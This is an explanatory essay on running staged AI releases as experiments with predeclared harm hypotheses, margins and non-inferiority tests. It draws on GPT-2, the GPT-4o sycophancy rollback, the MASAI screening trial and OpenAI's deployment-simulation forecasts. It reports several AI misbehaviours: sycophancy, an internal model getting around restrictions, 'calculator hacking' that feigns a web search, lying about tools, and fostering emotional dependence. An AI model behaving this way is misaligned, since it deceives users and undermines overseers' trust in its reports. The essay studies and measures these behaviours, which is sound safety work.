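# Designing staged AI deployments as experiments with predeclared safety hypotheses

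## Staged releases, and what would make one an experiment

A staged release makes an AI system available in steps, each reaching more people, tasks or permissions than the one before. AI developers often release new models this way. The early steps let a developer find faults while few people can be harmed by them, and they produce evidence about how the system behaves in real use. How much that evidence can prove depends on what the developer decided before the release began: which harm to count, how much of it to tolerate, and what result would halt the rollout. Recording these decisions gives the developer a predeclared hypothesis, which is a testable statement about the release with its measure and threshold fixed before anyone sees the data.

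The steps vary between companies, but five forms recur. In internal use, only the developer's own staff work with the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate phase between research and external release. In a closed preview, the developer picks which outsiders get access. GPT-5.6 went first to a "small group of trusted partners", according to *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026). An opt-in beta takes people who ask to join, sometimes through a waiting list, as GPT-3's private beta did (OpenAI, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, 2022). In a percentage rollout, the developer moves a share of users to the new version without their asking, then raises the share. General availability opens the system to everyone eligible. Companies skip and merge these steps. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*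 (Ruberry, 2026) calls a September release a "phased rollout", but a label like that doesn't show by itself which steps took place.

Whether a release step can be undone depends on the kind of access it gives. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or return users to the earlier version (a rollback). Once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the company can do neither. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

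### GPT-2 and the case for iterative deployment

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. It released the model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Anyone could download each size once it was released, so each step expanded what the public could do with the model but not who could use it. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the larger models' possible misuse, detection and biases.

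OpenAI called the decision an experiment from the start. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said the stages were meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a sensible precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

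OpenAI later turned the practice into a general principle called iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use it, and uses the lessons to improve the safeguards and the next system. *Our approach to AI safety* (OpenAI, 2023) justifies this approach by arguing that no amount of testing before release will predict all the ways people use or abuse a technology. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and it did stop hundreds of actors from misusing the model, but many of them had other aims, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies.

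A second argument for staged release is that mistakes with a weak system do less harm than mistakes with a strong one. A developer who releases weaker systems along the way avoids having "one shot to get it right", in the words of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Institutions also gain time to adapt. These arguments assume that progress is fairly smooth, because lessons from one system help with the next only if the two are similar. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states this assumption and acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* also says that OpenAI might change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and danger shifted far enough.

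The strongest recent evidence for the principle comes from OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff saw the model get around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

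Critics have challenged the premise that each release differs only slightly from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the magazine Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems differ so little. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Chaudhry objected that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI now presented its GPT-2 release as disproportionately cautious. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan that release and later led policy research at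 OpenAI, replied that it had already been iterative deployment. He also objected that the new account put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, because they would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company stopped shipping.

### What the stages could teach

Real use can reveal failures that nobody had thought of, and finding them takes little more than good monitoring and an open mind. It can also test whether a known kind of harm stays below a tolerable level. OpenAI's record is good evidence that deployment helps developers discover failures. It is much weaker evidence that the next stage will be safe if the current one passes without apparent problems, and the GPT-2 release shows why.

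In August 2019, when OpenAI released the 774 million version of GPT-2, it cited work by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. The company wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November the Cornell team's new credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355 million model, 6.72 for the 774 million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that these results made it more inclined to release the largest model, because the last increase was small. Both readings are defensible, because in August the company looked at how convincing the text was in absolute terms, and in November it looked at how much the largest model added. But it had not stated in any earlier announcement which comparison would count or how large an increase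 would lead it to withhold the model, so a wide range of scores could have accompanied the same decision.

The evidence on misuse was also limited by what OpenAI could observe. Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of working tools. They acknowledged that the most skilled groups, such as those working for states, would be hard to observe. Because people ran the downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI also didn't know how much it was used, so it had no total against which to judge its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse". In August the company had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, without saying how much of either it would take.

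### Rollout, gate and experiment

People use "staged release" for three arrangements that can look identical from outside. The first is a rollout, in which exposure grows with time. Exposure is the amount of real use from which evidence comes, counted in sessions, users or miles. A company might give a new version to 1% of users on Monday, 10% on Thursday and everyone the week after, unless somebody objects. Solaiman defines staged release in roughly this sense, as release in stages or gradually over a predetermined time. The release of GPT-2 was also partly a rollout. By November other groups had published larger models, and OpenAI continued with its original plan so that the field would have a complete test case.

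At a gate, exposure grows only if certain conditions hold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to such a gate. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group advises on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. This condition makes the next step depend on something other than the calendar, but it is worded loosely enough that two careful people could look at the same data and disagree on whether the model had met it.

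In an experiment, the developer chooses who gets the new version, and when, to test a stated claim. The developer randomly selects the 1% of users who get it on Monday and compares them with similar users on the old version. Everyone involved knows beforehand which difference would count against the release.

A release gate that checks only server load provides no evidence about harm, and a careful experiment changes nothing if the company will launch whatever the result. A safety experiment is worth running when its result determines whether the release goes ahead. One of OpenAI's pilots from the GPT-3 period came fairly close to this. The company had capped the length of the model's output because it expected long misleading articles to be the main threat. It then ran a pilot of long-form generation, saw that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies, and came to think that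 short posts might be the greater risk. The pilot had a claim, a measure and a consequence, but OpenAI's account of it gives no counts and no threshold.

A full experiment has seven parts. The table gives them for an invented case in which a company releases a new version of an assistant that writes and sends email. In this case, a harm event is a session in which the assistant sends a message to someone the user did not name. Over long use, the old version has averaged 2 harm events per 1,000 sessions.

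| Part | What the developer settles beforehand | The invented email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim that the data could contradict | The new version misdirects mail in fewer than 6 of every 1,000 sessions |
| Outcome | The harm to count, with a written definition | A session with a message to anyone the user did not name |
| Comparison | The standard for judging the result | The old version's 2 per 1,000 |
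| Sample | Whose use supplies the data, and how much of it | 1,000 sessions from randomly chosen users |
| Analysis plan | The step from counts to a verdict | Count harm events after session 1,000; up to four is a pass |
| Stopping rule | The event that ends or suspends the stage early | Any misdirected message that contains a password |
| Decision | The action that follows each verdict | Pass: open the next stage. Fail: rollback |

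A developer who chooses the early users also limits, in effect, which problems can show up, so the sample deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly to broaden the range of uses and partly so that outside auditors could share unflattering outputs without fear of losing access.

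Other fields have used such designs for decades, and three are useful models here. In drug trials, investigators write a protocol before they enrol anyone and then move from small studies to larger ones. In a canary release, software engineers give a new version to a small share of traffic to find faults before everyone gets it. Under vehicle permits, regulators let self-driving cars advance in steps, for example from testing with a safety driver to driving without one.

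### Rates, bounds and the two errors

Simple arithmetic shows that the email plan is too weak. Suppose the 1,000 sessions produce three harm events. The event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, so the rate in this sample is 3 per 1,000. Purely by luck, the same assistant might produce one event in the next 1,000 sessions and six in the 1,000 after that.

A confidence bound accounts for chance. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. For three events in 1,000 sessions, it is about 7.7 per 1,000 if the sessions are independent. The assistant has passed the test in the table, but the data are still compatible with a rate above the 6 per 1,000 that the hypothesis was supposed to exclude. More sessions would tighten the bound. Nine events in 3,000 sessions is the same observed rate, but the upper bound drops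 to about 5.2 per 1,000.

Any pass-or-fail rule can stop an acceptable release, which is a false alarm, or pass an unacceptable one, which is a missed harm. Statistical power is the chance that the test catches a harm of a given size, so it equals 100% minus the chance of missing that harm. The next table gives these chances for three variants of the email plan. The false-alarm column assumes that the new version has the same true rate as the old one, 2 per 1,000, and the other two columns assume a true rate of 6 per 1,000.

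| Plan | False alarm | Missed harm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sessions, fail at 5 events | 5% | 28% | 72% |
| 1,000 sessions, fail at 4 events | 14% | 15% | 85% |
| 3,000 sessions, fail at 11 events | 4% | 3% | 97% |

Under the original plan, an assistant that misdirects mail three times as often as its predecessor would pass more than a quarter of the time. A stricter cut-off would halve that risk but nearly triple the false alarms. Only the larger sample reduces both. Its 97% chance of detection assumes a true rate of 6 per 1,000. If the new version's rate were 4 per 1,000, double the old rate, the test with 3,000 sessions would detect the increase about 65% of the time.

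## Writing the safety hypotheses before anyone uses the model

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and it finished the rollout on Friday. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday OpenAI knew something had gone wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

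OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company weighed the favourable numbers against a few testers' unease and chose to launch.

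The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about these events and what followed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the objection, and nobody had decided beforehand what would stop the launch.

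OpenAI could have turned the testers' worry into a predeclared hypothesis, for example that the share of sycophantic answers would rise by less than one percentage point over the current version, and reviewers could have counted such answers in the A/B test. Thumbs-up ratings were a poor substitute for that count, because users sometimes approve of answers because they agree with them. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating as an extra signal in training the update, so the A/B test partly measured a quality that the training had already increased.

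Counting sycophantic answers was feasible. Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, the successor gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A developer that trains a model against a score needs a separate measure to judge the release, or it will repeat the mistake OpenAI made with the thumbs-up ratings.

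Even a well-measured hypothesis of this kind would not have prevented all of the harm. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. A new version no worse than GG would have passed. The most serious cases were also rare and slow to develop. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a small test would include few such people. Reviewers who score single answers would miss a relationship that builds up over weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time.

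### From "safe enough" to a testable claim

The following example, including all its figures, is invented to illustrate the procedure. A company offers an agent that uses a web browser to shop, make bookings, fill in forms and send messages for its users. The company has built a more capable version, which the product team calls "safe enough for wider release". No result could contradict that claim because it doesn't specify a harm, a rate or a standard of comparison.

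The first step is to name the harm, and mistakes by real browser agents suggest what to look for. When OpenAI tried its agent Operator on 100 sample tasks, it made consequential mistakes in 13 of them, according to Sherwood News. These included emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. Other mistakes were easy to undo. NZ Herald carried the account of a journalist who asked Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for $13.19, plus a tip and delivery fees, without asking for confirmation. These cases involve two separate harms. The agent can do something the user did not ask for, and the user can lose something for good. The egg buyer suffered the first harm, and a refund would have prevented the second.

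Next the company defines "unrequested consequential action" precisely enough that two reviewers, working separately, would reach the same verdict on the same session. It might define it as a completed purchase, message, form submission, deletion or change of settings that the user neither requested nor confirmed. The egg purchase then counts. The misdirected email is harder to classify, because the user did ask for an email, so the definition should also cover actions whose recipient, object, amount or date differs from the user's instruction. Two unrequested purchases in one session count as one harm event, because the rate is per session. The company logs attempts that the agent's safeguards block, but doesn't count them as harm events.

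Small differences in wording can change a verdict. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one drug trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, so the treatment appeared to cut the odds by about three quarters under one definition and hardly at all under another.

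The company can test its definition on old sessions before the release. Two reviewers independently classify the same sessions, and the company measures their agreement, usually with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Where the reviewers disagree, the company rewrites the definition and tests it again on different sessions.

Developers often use a language model as the grader because people can't read every session. For rare harms, its false positives can outnumber the real events. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it produces about 10 false events per 10,000 sessions, twice the old browser agent's true rate of 5. People therefore have to check each flagged session and read some unflagged ones to estimate how many events the grader misses.

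The grader's settings belong in the plan too. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) varied the prompts and settings of the classifying models on two tasks known to have no effect. Seven set-ups produced a false effect on an existing model, but six of those seven did not produce it on the next eligible model released. A product team could similarly tune a grader, even unintentionally, until the harm rate looked low. Thomas and colleagues recommend fixing in advance the prompt, the settings, the formula for the outcome and the treatment of unreadable answers.

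The company then chooses one primary outcome, which should measure the harm as directly as possible. The invented company counts actions that users didn't request. It could instead measure how often the agent asks for confirmation, as OpenAI did when it updated Operator's model and reported a rise from 92% to 94% of the relevant test cases (OpenAI). That rate is a useful check on a safeguard, but an agent could ask more often and still cause more harm, for instance if users stopped reading the requests.

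The company next sets the safety margin, which takes judgment as well as arithmetic. The old agent takes unrequested consequential actions in 5 of every 10,000 sessions, and the company decides that 10 would be unacceptable. The margin is an increase of 5 per 10,000, or 500 extra sessions with a harm event in every million. Somebody at the company has to defend that number by explaining what users get in return and why a smaller increase would be tolerable. People often skip this step. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, found four articles that gave no reason for their margin, four that set no specific margin, and one that called 10% typical of medical trials.

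Finally, the company writes down which results would support or refute each claim. The lower and upper confidence bounds are the lowest and highest rates that are plausible given the data.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Unrequested consequential actions stay near the old version's 5 per 10,000 sessions | Losses that the user cannot reverse stay below 1 per 100,000 sessions |
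| Harm event | A session with at least one such action | A session that causes at least one such loss |
| Unacceptable rate | 10 per 10,000 | 1 per 100,000, whatever the old version's rate |
| Result that supports the claim | Upper bound below 10 per 10,000 | Upper bound below 1 per 100,000 |
| Result that refutes it | Lower bound above 10 per 10,000 | Lower bound above 1 per 100,000 |

If the range includes the unacceptable rate, the claim remains undecided, and the company treats it as not passed. Hypothesis A supplies the primary outcome. Hypothesis B concerns a more serious and much rarer harm, so it takes far more sessions to test. Its definition also has to specify how long reviewers wait before calling a loss irreversible, since a refund may take weeks.

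### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5's personality warmer and announced that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous GPT-5 personality (quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*). The announcement didn't include the size of the tests or a margin, so the finding could come from a large test that ruled out all but a trivial increase or from one too small to detect a serious increase.

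The browser agent illustrates the second possibility. Suppose 10,000 sessions with the old version produce 5 harm events and 10,000 with the new version produce 10. A conventional test measures how surprising these results would be if the two versions were equally safe. In that case, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. Yet the observed rate has doubled, and the data are compatible with a new rate more than seven times the old one. Smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference, and with 100 sessions per version the company would almost certainly find none.

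Medical researchers have often made the error of claiming that two treatments are equivalent because a test failed to find a difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. According to the paper, 67% of the reports claimed equivalence after a failed test for a difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

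A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that investigators start from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the margin. They accept the new treatment only if the data rule this out. For a harm rate, with *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> as the true rates and *M* as the margin, the two hypotheses are:

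- Assumed at the start: *p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub> ≥ *M*
- To be shown: *p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub> < *M*

The new version passes if the upper confidence bound on the increase is below *M*. With 10 events in the new version and 5 in the old, the 95% upper bound on the increase is about 11 per 10,000 sessions. This is above the margin of 5, so the version fails, even though the same data showed no significant difference. Under this rule, a small test makes it harder for the developer to pass, because having fewer sessions raises the upper bound.

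Schumi and Wittes distinguish five possible outcomes. For each one, the table gives an invented range for the increase in harm events per 10,000 sessions, using a margin of 5.

| Plausible increase | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | The new version is safer | Pass |
| −2 to 3 | Either version may be safer, but a large increase is ruled out | Pass |
| −1 to 8 | The data are too thin to decide | Not passed |
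| 1 to 4 | The new version is worse, but by less than the margin | Pass |
| 6 to 12 | The new version is unacceptably worse | Fail |

As the fourth row shows, a version can be demonstrably more harmful than its predecessor and still pass, because the increase in harm is within the margin the company decided beforehand to accept.

If one version after another passes in this way, the harm accumulates. Schumi and Wittes call the medical equivalent "biocreep". If three successive browser agents each added 4 events per 10,000 sessions, the rate would climb from 5 to 17, even though each agent was within the margin of the one before. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* found that new treatments in registered trials did slightly better than the old ones on average, which is some reassurance for medicine. But AI developers replace their models far more often than doctors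 replace standard treatments, and OpenAI's return to the already sycophantic GG shows how a poor version can become the baseline. The invented company therefore keeps 10 per 10,000 as a fixed ceiling for all later versions.

Sloppy measurement also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose the true rates are 5 and 10 per 10,000, but reviewers catch only half of the events in each group. They will record rates of 2.5 and 5, so the true increase of 5 will appear to be 2.5, which is well inside the margin. In a test for benefit, missing events this way would usually weaken the investigator's case. So a developer needs to know how many harm events its reviewers miss before it can trust a passing result.

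### A field trial of AI with its margin set in advance

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a large Swedish trial, tested AI in this way. It compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The danger was that this would save work but miss more cancers.

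*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a trial in which investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The protocol set a 20% margin, allowing the rate with AI to be at most 1.2 times the standard rate.

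There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The upper end is just below 1.20, which is enough to show that AI is not worse by more than the 20% margin. The same data would not have met a 15% margin, so when investigators set the margin matters as much as its size. The data are compatible with up to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

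Cancer detection and false positives could be measured sooner than interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, while false positives were equally common in both groups. But a higher detection rate can include tumours that would never have caused trouble, whereas interval cancers are close to the harm that screening exists to prevent. Counting interval cancers took at least two more years, and the result still rests on a small number of them. The published rates correspond to about 175 among almost 106,000 women.

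MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can fix the harm, the margin and the analysis beforehand, then test AI in routine use. The trial had advantages that a test of a general-purpose model would lack. The software did one job, doctors already agreed on the harm and how to diagnose it, and the health service could follow up the women for years.

### Whether predeclaring changes the findings

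The best-known evidence comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on had their outcomes registered before publication, and only 2 showed such a benefit.

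Registration may be only part of the cause. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that other things may have changed around 2000. Registration is still a plausible part of the explanation because 12 of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered primary outcome, their investigators could have presented one of those benefits as the main result.

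Registration lets others catch people who switch outcomes, though it does not prevent switching. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 389 trials and found a change in 130. Two reviewers judged the changes independently and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92). Trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average, but this estimate is less secure than the count of changes because the difference nearly vanished when the researchers excluded trials with more than two groups.

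Leading journals often let such changes through. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials published in five leading journals over six weeks and found 58 with discrepancies that needed correcting. The published articles contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators had not declared as new. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found less benefit in psychology. It compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones and found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies, though they tended to have larger samples. An earlier comparison it cites found positive results in 44% of registered reports, whose plans are reviewed before data collection, and in 96% of ordinary papers. The formats differ in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap.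 Still, the gap and the outcome-switching studies together suggest that filing a dated plan does little unless someone independent reviews it beforehand and compares it with the report afterwards.

Drug investigators may be tempted to look for the one outcome that shows a benefit, whereas a developer releasing a product may be tempted to look for the measures that show no harm. If a company tracks ten measures and one gets worse, it can dismiss that one as noisy and use the other nine to justify the launch. Preregistration makes this visible if the company deposits its plan where the product team can't quietly change it, as OpenAI has done with forecasts of harm rates.

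### Harms that nobody predicted

Predeclared hypotheses can cover only harms the developer has thought of. The GPT-4o testers noticed something that no evaluation covered, and a team that looked only at its predeclared outcomes would have had even less reason to listen to them. In response, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good, and planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

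Alongside the predeclared tests, the company should look for problems its hypotheses didn't anticipate. It can set aside reviewers' time to read randomly chosen sessions without a checklist, and give testers, users and support staff a way to report anything odd. Random reading is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. Reviewers who read 500 random sessions have a 92% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 200 sessions, but only a 22% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 2,000.

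The channel for exploratory findings needs its own rules, or people could use it to get around the plan. Whoever reports such a finding labels it as exploratory. The company may respond by pausing a release or adding a safeguard, but it may never use the finding to approve a version that failed a predeclared test. The rule is deliberately asymmetric because a false alarm causes some delay, whereas a favourable finding picked out afterwards could let a harmful version through. Medical reporting standards leave similar room for changes. Goldacre and colleagues counted an altered outcome as correctly reported if the investigators openly declared the change, since there are often good reasons for one.

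A serious exploratory finding then becomes a hypothesis for the next stage. Suppose reviewers notice that the new browser agent reads through users' private messages when it needs only an order number. That is neither an unrequested consequential action nor an irreversible loss, so Hypotheses A and B don't cover it. The company defines the behavior, checks that two reviewers agree on the definition, sets a limit and tests the hypothesis on new sessions. It can't use the sessions in which the reviewers first noticed the problem, because those sessions prompted the hypothesis.

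## Forecasting harm rates before release and checking them afterwards

A company with an existing product can estimate a new version's harm rates before release by giving it past user requests and grading the answers, then check the estimates after release. OpenAI has done this for several models and preregistered its forecasts for one of them, the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results.

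OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, uses real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. These hard cases can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. In live use, the rate was about 0.06%.

### Replaying old conversations

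The newer method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
4. Freeze a grading prompt for each kind. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
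5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI learn from their data. They excluded business accounts, third-party software built on the models, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any chat with an attached file. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about the settings where models act most independently.

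Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses some kind of lie, the forecast rate and the rate measured after release will both be too low, so the forecast will still look accurate.

### What OpenAI registered

The researchers chose 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. For each category they forecast the rate between day 7 and day 21 after launch, and they registered three hypotheses:

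- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than estimates derived from Challenging Prompts, which were available for nine content categories.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at or above a threshold of about 3 per 100,000 answers.

To compare forecasts, the researchers scored each one by how surprising it made the live result. If the grader flags *K* of *N* live answers, a forecast rate *p* receives the score

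−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecast equal to the observed rate *K*/*N* gets the lowest possible score. One category was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the live rate was 35.2, which gives a score of about 0.0039. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have scored about 0.0033, so it would have been better to assume no change.

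### How accurate the forecasts were

Where a live rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. This comparison overstates the advantage of simulation. It pools three launches, two of which the researchers forecast in retrospect. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, where simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because its extremism prompts drew no unacceptable answers from any of the models. Nobody can know before a release which rates will change at least 1.5-fold. Across all nine GPT-5.4 categories that both methods covered, each predicted seven directions correctly.

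The predicted rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the launches. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, simulation also beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in six of nine categories.

Overall, simulation did not forecast harm rates better than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). This result depended mainly on a few common behaviours. Simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 322, much closer to the previous rate of 268 for GPT-5.2. Simulation did far better on lying about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 against a live rate of 207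 and a previous rate of 65. Rare harms hardly affected the average. Extremist content rose more than fivefold, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, but counted for about one seventieth as much as fabricated facts. A company that worries most about rare, serious harms should choose a score that gives them more weight.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the live rate tripled. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live service. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation, so that only the technical environment differed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

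Emotional dependence is a more worrying case, given what happened with GPT-4o. The forecast was for the rate to fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000 answers. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users in long conversations, the share of acceptable answers also improved, from 95.3% to 98.5%. But the rate after release was 32.1, about two and a half times the old one. The simulation behind the forecast covers only one answer at a time, so it can't reproduce how a user and a model influence each other. The researchers saw no meaningful gain when they tried simulating several turns, though, so the cause may lie elsewhere.

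The audit of live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted, but there is only weak evidence that the audit would have noticed one. In a retrospective test, it found calculator hacking in the simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, but calculator hacking was fairly common in that simulation, which made it easier to detect.

### The amendments

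The researchers filed their first forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 was rolling out on 5 March, and the system card has the same date. The discrepancy matters little for the test because the measurement period began on 12 March.

On 20 April the team filed new forecasts after making the simulation more realistic. It left the categories, period, hypotheses, scoring and statistical tests unchanged. According to the study, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Outsiders can check the filing date, but they have to take the team's word that it hadn't already seen the outcomes, since the measurement period had ended almost four weeks earlier.

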